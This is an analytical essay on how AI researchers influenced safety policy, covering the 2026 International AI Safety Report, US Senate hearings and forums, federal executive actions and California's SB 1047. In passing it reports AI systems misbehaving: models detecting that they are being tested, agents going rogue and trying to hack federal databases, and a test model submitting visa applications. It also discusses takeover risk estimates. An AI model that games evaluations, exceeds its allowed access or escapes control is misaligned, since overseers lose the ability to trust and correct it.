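The experiments did not settle the disagreement among experts. The 2026 edition still describes opinion as varying greatly. Some experts regard human extinction as plausible, while others think that AI will never become capable of causing it or that monitoring would catch the problem in time. They mostly disagree about what future systems will be able and inclined to do, and an experiment on a present-day model can shift such a forecast only a little. Bengio puts more weight on the new results. He told Transformer that several concerns had been "only theoretical until this year" and that nobody could now be "in total denial" about them. The evidence did improve, but most of it concerns ability, the first of the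 three conditions, and much less concerns the second.

### How the report handles dissent

The interim edition states that its contributors continued to disagree on several questions, "minor and major", and ends with a note from the chair and a page headed "Differing views". The 2026 edition has no separate page for differing views. It notes disagreements in the text, with phrases such as "some experts" and "others think", and cites published work on each side.

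The report puts each objection next to the evidence it concerns, which is more useful than listing dissents at the end. But when it attributes an objection to "some experts", readers cannot tell whether that means a handful of people or half the field, or whether any of them helped write the section.

In Delhi, Bengio said that scientists who write for policymakers should make no claim that could be false, and that they need a group around them because everyone is biased, himself included. This standard is demanding and protects well against hype, but it also encourages statements about what people believe, since "some experts consider extinction plausible" is true whatever the real probability is. The section on jobs avoids this problem better than the one on loss of control. It explains that economists disagree partly because they make different assumptions about whether AI will eventually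 do nearly all tasks more cheaply than people, and whether new kinds of work will appear. A minister can use this explanation, for example by watching which assumption is coming true.

The report's contributors included researchers less alarmed about AI. Narayanan was a senior adviser to both the interim and the 2026 editions, and his frequent co-author Sayash Kapoor was one of the writers in 2026. The text discusses LeCun's view that AI poses no grave threat, but he is not listed as a senior adviser to either edition, so he did not have the chance to argue over the draft in that role.

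### The evidence dilemma

Bengio and colleagues organise the 2026 edition around what they call the "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Governments that act too early may entrench measures that are ineffective or harmful, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious damage.

Biological weapons are an example of a risk that is hard to measure. Researchers run "uplift" studies to test whether a chatbot makes an attack easier, comparing people who have the AI model with people who have, for example, only the internet. National laws and weapons treaties limit what researchers can test, so they often use harmless stand-in tasks, such as growing low-risk bacteria. Early studies mostly found small effects or none, but they had few participants and used models that soon became outdated. In a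 later Anthropic study, models without safeguards gave substantial help on such tasks. OpenAI's o3 model also outperformed 94 per cent of experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory procedures. Neither result settles whether a novice could build a weapon, because the novice would still have to get the materials and carry out the work.

In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each released models with extra safeguards, such as filters on questions and answers, before anyone had settled whether the models were dangerous. OpenAI called this a "precautionary approach" and acknowledged that it had no "definitive evidence" that its models had reached a dangerous level of capability. Anthropic likewise said it could not rule the danger out.

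A careful scientific assessment can make the dilemma worse, because an official who would rather do nothing can cite every "uncertain" and "limited evidence" as a reason to wait. The UN panel, which Bengio co-chairs, warned in July 2026 that clear evidence may come only after governments have lost the chance to use it, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). Waiting may not produce better evidence either, because models increasingly detect when they are being tested, developers withhold important information, and some of the most relevant experiments would be illegal or dangerous to publish.

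The opposing argument is that acting on weak evidence also harms people. Josephine Teo, Singapore's digital minister, said at the Delhi summit that badly targeted rules could slow innovation and give citizens a "false promise" of protection. Michael Kratsios, the White House technology adviser, went much further at the same summit, arguing that a focus on "speculative risks" protects established companies from competition and shuts developing countries out of the AI economy, as Mint's *'US totally rejects global AI governance'* reports.

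Teo's point is a good reason to choose measures carefully, but it doesn't support waiting for proof in every case. A filter on virology questions is a fairly small burden, and a company can loosen it if the danger turns out to be small. Stopping the training of new models for years would be a far greater burden and should need much stronger evidence. Policy can reflect this difference through "if-then" commitments, in which a developer decides in advance which test results will trigger which safeguards. India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, singled out such commitments in a foreword to the 2026 edition. They let governments and companies agree on a response before they agree on how likely the danger is. However, they depend on tests that a model cannot recognise and game, and the report finds that these are getting harder to design.

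### Why the United States is missing in 2026

The United States supported the report at Bletchley and had an official on the panel in 2024. The first full edition also named the US Department of Commerce. For the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues list nominees from 29 nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU. The 29 nations are the same as in the interim edition, except that the United States is missing.

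Bengio confirmed that American officials had commented on earlier versions of the 2026 report but declined to endorse the final one. The Department of Commerce has not publicly explained why. The officials may have objected to something in the report, or the administration may have been withdrawing from international bodies in general. The United States left the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization in January 2026, weeks before the report was published.

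The general retreat seems the more likely explanation. On 20 February Kratsios told the Delhi summit that the United States would "totally reject global governance of AI", and complained that too many international forums encouraged fear. In Paris a year earlier, Vice President JD Vance had warned against "excessive regulation". Both men objected to the whole approach, and neither is known to have disputed a particular finding. But the United States did comment on drafts, which suggests it had not rejected the project entirely, so a dispute over content remains possible.

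Although the US government had left, researchers from Stanford, Harvard, Princeton and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology wrote for the 2026 edition, and the leading American AI companies reviewed it. The government's absence probably did little damage to the science. The political loss was greater, since most of the companies the report discusses are American and Washington has more power over them than any other government on the list.

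The episode also tested the report's design in practice. Under the IPCC's rules, the United States could have bargained over the wording of the summary, but here its only real way to protest was to withhold its name, which did not stop Bengio from publishing.

By October 2026, the administration had reversed its request that American developers not share new models with Britain's AI Security Institute before release, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), which cited the Telegraph. The reversal did not put an American back on the panel.

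### What governments have done with it

The summits gave the report a regular audience. Britain and its partners timed each edition to come out before a summit, and ministers wrote forewords. The report's Office of the Chair announced in *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026) that the findings would "inform discussions" in Delhi. Bengio told Transformer that he expected no treaties from the meeting, though he thought such gatherings helped countries coordinate informally. By then the summit series had changed its name from AI Safety to AI Impact, which Kratsios welcomed as a sign that the discussion had moved on.

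Governments have also publicised the findings at home. Australia's industry department has a web page on Bengio and colleagues' second edition that names the country's panel member, Liming Zhu of the national science agency. In June 2026 officials and policy advisers discussed the same edition at the British High Commission in Ottawa. BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails* describes participants calling for Canada and other middle-sized powers to set rules together. One doubted that a call by Canada's prime minister for a pause in AI development would achieve anything at present. The report gave the participants a reason to meet and a common set of facts, but they made no decisions.

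During the Delhi session on the report, Teo described a new Singapore law that makes online services remove harmful AI-generated images once someone has notified them. Singapore passed the law the year before the 2026 edition, which documents this kind of abuse, and Teo attributed it to the harm itself and to public anger, without crediting the first edition. She did agree with Bengio that systems of several interacting AI agents would feature prominently when Singapore next updated its priorities for safety research. If they do, it would be reasonable to give the report a small share of the credit, along with the many other researchers who were already worried about agents.

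The report's influence on Britain's AI Security Institute is almost impossible to separate from the institute's role in producing it, because the institute supplies most of the secretariat and the report uses its test results as evidence. When the two have the same priorities, either could have influenced the other. In Delhi, the institute's director, Adam Beaumont, praised the report's treatment of cyberattacks and named cybersecurity as the risk he was watching most closely, but he also attributed that choice to his background in national security. The directors' letter that Burnham quoted in November 2026 also reached the prime minister much more directly than an international assessment does.

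It is similarly hard to show that the report has influenced law. The 2026 edition notes that a few jurisdictions have begun to turn voluntary safety practices into legal requirements, but this describes what legislators had already done. If a later law cited the report, that would show that officials found it a convenient authority, but they might have passed the same law without it. Showing that the report changed a decision would require an earlier plan, a finding that contradicted it, and an official who said that the finding was the reason for the change. No official gave such an account in any of these cases.

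Nelson hoped that the report would give politicians "stronger political spines", and a good summary of evidence can do that for those who already want to act. Bengio defended the original ban on recommendations but said that policymakers needed more help getting from the evidence to a decision. In Delhi he proposed that scientists, economists and other social scientists should set out a range of reasonable policy options, including doing nothing, and describe the likely consequences of each without choosing between them. Such a list would bring the scientists closer to politics, since leaving an option out is a way of arguing against it. It would also make their influence easier to detect, because a government's choice of an unusual option from the list would be much easier to trace to them than its agreement that AI was advancing quickly.

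## The United States Congress and White House

On 25 July 2023, Bengio told a US Senate subcommittee how he would regulate AI, though he may not recommend policies in the international report. Stuart Russell and Dario Amodei testified with him. Richard Blumenthal, the subcommittee's Democratic chair, and Josh Hawley, its senior Republican, both wanted legislation. More than three years later, Congress has passed no general law on frontier AI. The White House acted within months of the hearing, but the next president undid much of that work.

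### What three witnesses asked for

Amodei spent most of his opening statement on biological weapons. Anthropic and outside specialists had spent six months studying whether AI could supply the expert knowledge that textbooks leave out. *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2023) records him saying that models could already supply some of this knowledge, though "incompletely and unreliably", and might supply all of it in two to three years. He wanted new models to pass tests before release, including some run by outsiders and government experts. He also wanted a secure supply chain for AI chips and more money for the National Institute of Standards and Technology, because nobody yet knew how to test models well.

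Bengio asked for licences, independent audits, and spending on safety research that at least matched the world's spending on making AI more capable. When Blumenthal asked about elections, Bengio suggested a more immediate step, stopping companies from publishing large trained models that anyone could then adapt.

Russell made the most detailed requests. In written testimony (*Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing*, 2023), he admitted that nobody could write a rule that would ban only the systems that threaten human existence, so he proposed banning particular behaviours instead. The maker of a system that copied itself or broke into other computers would have to withdraw it from the market. Every system would also need a proven means of shutting it down. He saw these as minimum conditions that a dangerous system might still meet. He also rejected the claim that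 AI was impossible to regulate, noting that sandwiches had far more rules.

| Witness | Request | What the federal government later did |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei | A secure supply chain for chips and models | Tightened chip export controls in October 2023, a year after introducing them |
| Amodei | Compulsory safety tests before release | Signed voluntary testing agreements with companies from 2024 |
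| Amodei | Money for NIST and for shared research computing | Gave the US AI Safety Institute about $10 million and started a pilot computing programme |
| Bengio | Licences and independent audits | Made developers report on the largest models, until the 2025 repeal; obtained voluntary promises of audits in 2026 |
| Bengio | Safety research funded on the scale of AI development | Nothing close to that scale |
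| Bengio | An end to the release of large trained models | Left the choice to companies; encouraged open models from 2025 |
| Russell | An agency that can write rules | Set up a testing institute and a task force, neither of them a regulator |
| Russell | Withdrawal of systems that behave unacceptably | Created no recall power specific to AI |
| Russell | A compulsory shutdown mechanism | Nothing |
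| Russell | A right to know when one is talking to a machine | No general federal right |
| Russell | A ban on algorithms that can decide to kill | Agreed with China in 2024 that people must control the use of nuclear weapons; no wider ban |

The government did the most on chips, where its policy was in place before Amodei testified. It also funded some research and testing. It did the least to impose on companies the legal duties the witnesses wanted.

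The National AI Research Resource, the shared computing programme, can be traced to Fei-Fei Li and colleagues at Stanford, who had campaigned for a national research cloud since 2020. Li also sat on the federal task force that planned the programme. It is good evidence that a scientist can influence federal policy, but not that she did so by warning of danger, because the programme was meant to give university researchers the computing power that companies have.

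It is harder to show that the hearing itself changed anything. Blumenthal said in his opening remarks that he had already "come to the conclusion" that the country needed a regulatory agency. He had read the witnesses' written testimony by then, but Altman had also proposed a licensing agency to the same subcommittee in May. In September, Blumenthal and Hawley published a framework that included licences and an independent oversight body. The framework, which never became law, was the closest any senators came to what Bengio and Russell wanted.

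Hawley had warned that this might happen, saying that in his time in the Senate he had heard much talk about restraining technology companies but seen "absolutely zero movement" towards a vote on a serious bill. He was also suspicious of Amodei, one of the witnesses, and made him confirm Google's reported $300 million investment in Anthropic for a stake of at least 10 per cent. Compulsory testing would have bound Anthropic too, so Amodei was partly arguing against his company's interest, though a well-funded laboratory could comply more easily than a new competitor.

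The witnesses also differed on priorities. Hawley ended by asking each for one or two things Congress should do immediately. According to Gibson Dunn's *Senate Judiciary Committee Seeks Guidance on Effective AI Regulation* (2023), Russell chose the agency and the power to remove systems from the market, Bengio chose investment in safety, and Amodei chose testing and auditing, enforced by either a new agency or an existing one. A senator who wanted to take a modest step could adopt Bengio's recommendation alone.

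### LeCun's case for open models

LeCun testified to the Senate Intelligence Committee on 19 September 2023. In his written testimony, *Testimony of Yann LeCun* (2023), he identified himself at the start as Meta's chief AI scientist and said that his work there did not involve developing products or policies. The written testimony was much milder than his remarks to the press. He did not call anyone's fears ridiculous or mention extinction.

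He admitted that language models had surprised him, but thought they were far from human intelligence and had little ability to reason. He pointed out that a child quickly learns to clear a dinner table and fill a dishwasher, which no machine could do. This was a fair objection to the claim that human-level AI had nearly arrived, but a weaker one to Amodei's worry about biology, since a model that cannot do these chores may still know a great deal about viruses. Bengio made much the same point to senators that December.

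LeCun mainly recommended that companies share many, though not necessarily all, of their models openly. He argued that outsiders could then look for weaknesses, small firms could build on systems they could not afford to train, and American models would become the standard before a rival country's did. Meta, his employer, had released Llama 2 for download that July, so he was also defending its strategy.

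LeCun and Bengio disagree about the comparison between open AI models and open-source software. When someone finds a flaw in an open-source web browser, the developers publish a repair, and most users install it because they want a browser that works. A person who wants a model to help with an attack has no reason to install a repair. Bengio told the Senate that researchers had stripped Llama 2 of its safety protections for a few hundred dollars. Openness does help people find such problems, as LeCun said, but it does not let the developer fix copies on other people's computers. How much this matters depends on how dangerous the model is, and in 2023 the two men disagreed more about that than about software.

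LeCun also praised the voluntary commitments that seven companies, including Meta, had made at the White House on 21 July. Blumenthal had called the same commitments unspecific and unenforceable, and Russell had complained that the companies promised only to "give significant attention" to the worst behaviours. Federal policy has since stayed closer to LeCun's advice than to Russell's. But LeCun's testimony cannot have produced the commitments, which were already two months old. It may have reassured some senators.

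### The closed forums

That autumn Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader of the Senate, and three colleagues from both parties held nine closed "AI Insight Forums". *US Senate AI Working Group Releases Policy Roadmap* (Miller, Lennett and Hendrix, 2024) reports that more than 150 experts took part. The first forum, on 13 September, was mostly company heads, including Altman, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, with some union and civil rights leaders. Hinton, LeCun and Li are not on any of the nine participant lists. Aidan Gomez attended the forum on innovation, and Margaret Mitchell and Arvind Narayanan attended one on uses of AI that already affect people's lives.

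The eighth forum, on 6 December, dealt with what Schumer (2023), in *Senator Schumer Opening Statement*, called "doomsday scenarios". Its seventeen participants included Bengio, Russell, Andrew Ng, Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan, Aleksander Madry of OpenAI and Martin Casado of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, as well as a trade unionist, a biosecurity specialist and the head of a robotics company. The Office of Senator Schumer's *Statements From The Eighth Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence* lists written statements from fifteen of them.

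Schumer planned an hour on the risks and an hour on solutions. Each guest would have had about seven minutes if they had split those two hours equally and the senators had said nothing. The written statements are therefore a better guide to the guests' advice than people's memories of the conversation, though nobody can be sure which senators read them.

### Bengio and Ng

In *Written Statement of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, Bengio (2023) went further than he had in July. He proposed that anyone who wants to build a potentially catastrophic system should have to show that it would be safe before fully training it, as a drug company must show that a medicine is safe before selling it. The government would track such systems and could stop their development. A regulator would hold a one-way off-switch and decide whether a powerful model could be released openly, a choice the company's chief executive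 now makes.

Regulators cannot know a model's abilities before it exists, so Bengio suggested using the amount of training computation as a rough first sign of danger. He wanted several publicly funded nonprofit laboratories in different democracies to develop safe systems that could help defend against dangerous ones. He also acknowledged that no one could be fully confident about dangers that researchers had not reproduced in a laboratory.

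Ng thought this approach was wrong to regulate AI models rather than their uses. He had founded Google's deep-learning research team and now ran AI Fund, which builds and finances AI start-ups, so heavy rules on developers could hurt his business. *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum* (Ng, 2023) compares an AI model to an electric motor. A large motor can do more damage than a small one, but either could power a bad medical device or help run a weapons laboratory. Governments regulate the device and the weapon, and Ng thought they should treat AI the same way, with stricter rules for services that reach more people.

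He also tried to calculate the risk of extinction over a century. By his estimates, a leading system would have to adopt a goal that involved wiping out humanity (less than a 1 in 1,000 chance), other AI systems would have to fail to notice or stop it (less than 1 in 100), and it would have to obtain the means to kill everyone (less than 1 in 100). Multiplying these upper limits gives 1 in 10 million.

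Ng presented the figures as an illustration whose assumptions others could debate, and the method is useful because it makes people say which step they doubt. But the result depends on three guesses. If each step had a 10 per cent chance, the combined chance would be 1 in 1,000, which most governments would take very seriously for a disaster of that size. The second step also depends on the first. If one leading system turns against people because of a flaw in how companies train these systems, the others may have the same flaw and be poor guards against the first. Ng also estimated the chance of only one route to disaster, so his result is a poor guide to the total risk.

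One of Ng's premises was that advanced systems already knew that people wanted them to obey the law and avoid harm. But according to CNN's *Trump announces leadership of AI task force* (2026), AI agents have since gone rogue and tried to hack into federal databases. None of them was trying to exterminate anyone, so Ng's first step could still be very unlikely, but a system that knows what people want evidently may not do it.

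One of the year's cases also weakens Ng's comparison with motors. Ng regarded a model under test in a company's data centre as technology that becomes an application only when engineers build a product with it. Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the first case to come before President Donald Trump's AI task force in October 2026 concerned an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. Rules that begin with the finished product would apply too late to cover such an incident. Ng's argument is much stronger for the everyday harms he listed, such as unfair lending software or misleading medical advice, where the use matters far more than the model's size.

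The two men disagreed about the risk of extinction, but both wanted the government to employ people who could investigate AI's risks. Ng asked for more money for NIST and the Department of Energy, so that their staff could set out the steps that would lead to each supposed catastrophe and estimate its likelihood. He also wanted a law giving regulators, academics and journalists access to information from the largest platforms.

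### From the statements to the Senate roadmap

The four senators in the Senate AI Working Group published their *Roadmap for AI policy in the United States Senate* on 15 May 2024. They wrote that participants in the December forum "varied substantially" in their concern about catastrophe but mostly agreed that more research and collaboration were needed. Their recommendations reflect both the disagreement about risk and the support for research and collaboration.

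Bengio had asked for proof of safety before training, but the senators asked committees to develop a framework for deciding when the law should require any evaluation before release. He wanted a regulator to rule on open release, while they suggested that committees investigate the question. Their section on risk does not mention the off-switch he proposed. They also encouraged companies not to release systems that failed to meet standards set by industry.

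Ng had somewhat more success, since the senators wanted existing consumer and civil rights law to apply to AI and supported more money for NIST, including the US AI Safety Institute. But they did not adopt his central principle. They favoured rules based on what a model can do, rather than on its size or use, with substitute measures where tests could not yet show its abilities. The substitute measures resemble Bengio's argument for counting computation, but they also resemble the executive order that President Joe Biden had signed the previous October, so Bengio may not have been the source.

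In July, Russell had made a more unusual suggestion, that computer hardware should check whether a program was safe before running it. The senators similarly asked committees to study security mechanisms built into advanced AI chips. Few people outside the field would think of this, so the overlap is better evidence of his influence than a general call for testing. But the senators raised the idea in a passage about export controls, which aim to keep chips from rival countries. Other specialists were promoting similar devices for that purpose, so Russell at most helped to make the idea familiar.

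The senators' document took its figure of $32 billion a year for federal research from the National Security Commission on AI, and all the participants in the innovation forum had backed raising spending to that level. IAPP, the privacy professionals' association, noted that the senators sought at least that amount while making "minimal calls for explicit guardrails". The Future of Life Institute worried that leaving the details to committees could delay a law until it was too late to be useful.

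Research was the only proposal that all the expert advisers supported, so it was the only one politicians could safely take up. To pass a law on frontier AI, senators would have had to side with either Bengio or Ng in an election year, while the leading companies were divided over licences. The disagreement among scientists was probably not the main obstacle, but it gave anyone who preferred to wait a respectable reason to do so.

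The subcommittee continued its hearings in September 2024 with testimony from Mitchell, former OpenAI researcher William Saunders and two policy specialists (Hendrix, 2024, *Transcript*). A later update to *Group of U.S. Senators Unveils Comprehensive Policy Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence* (Werner, 2024) reports that Congress had still passed no comprehensive AI law by August 2025. That April, Congress had passed a narrower law against publishing intimate images of people without their consent, including AI fakes. The roadmap had supported action on those images, which already had known victims and could be addressed without settling an argument about the future. States, above all California, moved ahead with their own rules for frontier models.

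### The 2023 executive order

The White House sought Hinton's advice in May 2023, but he was an awkward adviser. He told the Guardian that he tended to disagree with the US government about national security, as Royle reported. He supposed that the Defense Department believed only it could be trusted to handle AI safely, and remarked that it was also "the only group of people to actually use nuclear weapons". He described himself as a socialist who opposed private ownership of computing power.

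Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 included little of this. It used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets the government direct industry for national defence, to require companies to tell the government when they were training a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and to share the results of their safety tests. The threshold was a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences. The order also directed NIST to develop testing guidelines.

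Bengio called the reporting duty an important first step but said it imposed no controls. That provision did not stop a company from releasing a model after reporting alarming results. Ng thought the threshold was as foolish as regulating motors by horsepower. It seems defensible as a way of deciding which developers to question, since it placed no burden on most of them and showed officials where to look, though it would have been a poor way of deciding which models to ban.

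The best account of outside influence on the order is a December 2023 Politico report that the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute, played a key part in drafting it, including its reporting rules. Politico also reported that RAND had received large grants from Open Philanthropy, a funder worried about catastrophic AI risk. RAND's head, Jason Matheny, had worked in Biden's White House and knew the officials. He could supply staff and draft language, unlike Hinton, who has said he is not a policy expert.

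The order's special threshold for biology suggests that somebody had convinced the drafters of that danger. Amodei is a plausible candidate. He told the Senate in July that Anthropic had briefed a number of officials on its study, and that all of them found the results "disquieting". But Russell had cited a separate exercise in which chatbots suggested four potential pandemic pathogens to students within an hour, and RAND was also working on the subject. Because several people were giving officials the same warning, the order would probably have covered biology without any one of them.

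### Christiano inside the government

The Biden administration announced the US AI Safety Institute, within NIST, two days after the order. In April 2024 Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo named Paul Christiano the institute's head of AI safety. His job was to design and run tests of frontier models, especially for abilities that could threaten national security.

VentureBeat reported in March 2024 that some NIST employees were threatening to resign over Christiano's expected appointment because they feared his links to effective altruism would damage the agency's reputation for objectivity. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, and it has put a lot of money into preventing AI catastrophe. Christiano had publicly estimated a 10 to 20 per cent chance of an AI takeover that killed many or most people.

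His defenders answered that he was exceptionally well qualified. He had helped develop the method of training models on human preferences, and the research centre he founded had tested GPT-4 before its release. The critics had reason for concern, because an agency that sets standards depends on people trusting its neutrality, and a tester who expects disaster might design tests that make disaster look likely. But very few people in 2024 had tested a frontier model for dangerous abilities, and most of those had taken up the work because they were worried. The practical safeguard is to publish the test methods so that sceptics can check them.

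In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the U.S. AI Safety Institute access to major new models before and after release. Later that year the institute and its British counterpart jointly tested one model from each company. Government experts were now examining models before release, as Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked, but they needed the companies' permission, and a company did not have to hold back a model that failed a test.

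### Repeal and a new name

Trump repealed Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, which ended the reporting duty. The administration argued that such rules held back American companies. It took a similar position abroad, later declining to endorse Bengio's 2026 report and voting against the United Nations' scientific panel.

In June 2025 the Commerce Department kept the U.S. AI Safety Institute but renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The department directed its staff to focus on demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, evaluate foreign AI systems, and oppose foreign rules that burdened American companies. The center continued to make voluntary testing agreements.

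The new administration dropped the word "safety" and the reporting requirement but kept the testers, probably because of national security. Officials who had no patience for talk of extinction could still see the use of a laboratory that could test whether a model, especially a Chinese one, helped with hacking. Scientists who want their work to survive a change of administration might take note of that, although an institute that has to justify itself on national security grounds may find it harder to study loss of control.

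### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump kept calling fears about AI a "hoax", but by the autumn of 2026 he was under pressure to act. CNN links the pressure to the rogue agents, growing calls for limits on AI and public anger about data centres ahead of the midterm elections. At the end of September he hosted AI executives at the White House, where they signed a self-regulation accord that he called "morally binding".

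On 4 October he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal policy; "Super Intelligence" is his preferred name for AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, the head of the government's personnel office. None of the four is a machine-learning researcher. Kupor used to be a managing partner at Andreessen Horowitz, the firm that Casado represented at the December forum.

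Trump said the force would consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, infrastructure providers and AI companies, according to the Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). He did not mention scientists. Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the outside participants include Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, and David Sacks, a venture capitalist who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers. Researchers at AI companies may still advise the force through their employers, but only with the company's approval.

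The force adopted its charter at its first meeting, on 15 October, and must report within 120 days, by mid-February 2027, unless the White House extends the deadline. Its leaders expect industry to remain the main manager of risk. They discussed no new laws or rules at the meeting, according to Stan (2026) in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*. They warned companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" of incidents, and Michael is to build a system for laboratories to report breaches and other failures. This would restore some of the reporting the government lost when Trump repealed the 2023 order, though companies would now report failures rather than the models they planned to train. The force cannot easily compel them because it has no statutory authority, Stan notes.

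Scientists may still be heard through the president's science advisers, from whom the force has commissioned a report on AI risk. The report is to cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and "model control and accountability". The last topic is close to the problem of control that Russell described to the Senate in 2023, though it was probably included more because of the agents that escaped control than because of his testimony. The charter also allows the White House to pass the force's work to a government agency after the 120 days. That agency could become the one Russell wanted if Congress gave it the power to make rules.

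The companies have promised to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of 2026, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026). An independent board is due to hold its first meeting by 31 January 2027 and will judge whether the companies are keeping to the accord. Bengio asked the Senate to make independent audits a condition of a licence, whereas these auditors will work for the companies they examine, and no company will need a licence.

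## California's two frontier AI bills

In 2024 the California legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have put binding rules on frontier AI, which Congress had avoided doing. Famous researchers campaigned for and against it. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, had introduced the bill in February. Governor Gavin Newsom, also a Democrat, vetoed it in September and asked Fei-Fei Li, one of its best-known critics, to help lead a study of what the state should do instead. A year later he signed SB 53, a much milder bill that Wiener had also written.

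### What SB 1047 would have required

The bill covered models that took more than $100 million and more than 10^26 computing operations to train, the same computing threshold as in Biden's executive order. Before training such a model, a developer would have needed cybersecurity safeguards, a way to shut the model down completely and reasonable measures to prevent critical harm, according to the summary in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). Lovely (2024), in *California’s AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry*, describes critical harm as a mass-casualty event or at least $500 million in damage.

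Before release, the developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause or enable such harm, and could not have released it if it posed an unreasonable risk. An outside auditor would have checked compliance. A new Board of Frontier Models would have issued guidance and updated the definition of a covered model. Companies that rent out large computing clusters would have had to check whether a customer meant to train a covered model. The bill also included protections for whistleblowers and plans for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for research.

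For a first offence that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the state could have fined a developer up to 10 per cent of the cost of the computing used in training, and up to 30 per cent for a repeat offence.

The state Senate approved the bill by 32 votes to 1 in May, according to The Markup (2024). Wiener then amended it several times, removing criminal penalties for perjury and limiting the shutdown duty to models still under the developer's control. A company that adapted someone else's model would have its own duties only if it spent more than $10 million doing so. Anthropic pressed for further changes, which spared a company from punishment unless its model harmed the public, according to Brice (2024) in *California’s governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill*.

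### The case for the bill

On 7 August Hinton, Bengio, Russell and the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig wrote to Newsom and the leaders of the legislature. In *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024), they called the bill "the bare minimum for effective regulation". They pointed out that developers would need no licence, would assess risks themselves and would not be strictly liable for a catastrophe. The bill Bengio was defending required far less than he had asked the US Senate for in 2023.

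The four professors conceded that the nature and timing of the dangers were uncertain, but thought them "probable and significant enough" to justify testing. Some investors had dismissed the dangers as science fiction. The professors replied that companies that believed this should not object to being held accountable for them. This argument is good for liability, which costs little if no disaster happens, but weaker for tests and audits, which a company pays for either way. The professors' answer on those costs was that the bill affected only companies able to spend $100 million on a model, and that the large developers had already promised to take many of the same measures.

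A week later, Bengio (2024) replied to Li in *California's AI safety bill will protect consumers and innovation*. He argued that a law would level the playing field between companies, since voluntary promises constrain only the companies that keep them. He also wrote that companies should not "grade their own homework", which is in tension with his praise for a bill that relied on self-assessment. The auditor partly resolves the contradiction, because an outsider would at least have checked that the company had done the work.

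Bengio's best argument concerned models that anyone can download. People were using one such model to generate child pornography on a massive scale, in breach of the developer's terms, and nobody could withdraw it. He concluded that the checks on much more capable models had to come before release.

The supporters had interests too. Hinton was an investor in Cohere in 2023. Bengio and Russell both led research centres working on AI safety, a field that compulsory testing would probably enlarge. A note beneath Bengio's article disclosed that Wiener's office had helped to arrange it. In September Hinton also joined employees of leading AI companies in signing a statement of support, as Axios reported in *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024). The employees' signatures are some of the better evidence that the safeguards were practical, because they would have had to carry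 out the safeguards themselves, and several of their employers disliked the bill.

### The case against it

Li (2024), in *California’s well-intended AI bill will harm the U.S. ecosystem*, was mainly concerned about people who build on other people's models. She argued that developers cannot predict every use of a model, so the risk of liability for misuse would make them defensive. Universities would suffer most, because they cannot afford to train large models and depend on those that companies release. She called the $100 million threshold arbitrary and noted that it could also cover universities if governments gave them the funding for computing that she thought they needed. She also criticized the bill for ignoring bias and deepfakes, which were already causing harm.

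In an essay for TIME, Ng again argued for regulating uses rather than models. He added that the bill's duties were so vague that companies would hire "armies of lawyers" to interpret them. He thought the bill could reduce safety, since academics need open models to find flaws and test remedies.

LeCun put the economic case most bluntly. Lovely quotes him predicting that Meta would be fine but "AI start-ups will just die", because they depended on open models. His remark about Meta has substance, because a rich company can afford to comply or can simply stop releasing its models, and the firms that had used them for free would then bear much of the cost. VentureBeat reported that LeCun publicly rebuked the bill's supporters the day after Hinton endorsed it.

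Some of the criticism was out of date or wrong. Li warned that a compulsory "kill switch" would devastate open-source development, but the amended bill did not require developers to be able to shut down copies outside their control. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) cites that amendment and the $10 million threshold as responses to the open-source community. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often criticises the AI industry, complained in his open letter *Dear Fei-Fei* that Li's account of liability did not match his reading of the bill. Other complaints had been fair when critics first made them. Brookings notes that under the text of 16 May a developer could have altered another company's model indefinitely without taking over the liability for it.

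The conflict over open models remained after the amendments. Bengio himself wrote that for open models much more advanced than today's, compliance would "not be a trivial box-checking exercise". He wanted companies to test models before publishing them because they could not recall them afterward, while Li feared that cautious companies would not publish at all. If both were right, the bill would have prevented some dangerous releases and some useful ones, but nobody had a good estimate of how many of each.

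All three opponents had money or employers involved. Li had founded World Labs, a start-up that had raised $230 million and whose backers included Andreessen Horowitz, the firm that campaigned hardest against the bill. Li's article in Fortune did not mention this, as Lovely points out in an article that favours the bill. Ng ran AI Fund and chaired two companies. LeCun's employer, Meta, opposed the bill. However, Li had been campaigning for university computing well before she founded World Labs, so her worry about academics was probably sincere.

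### The veto

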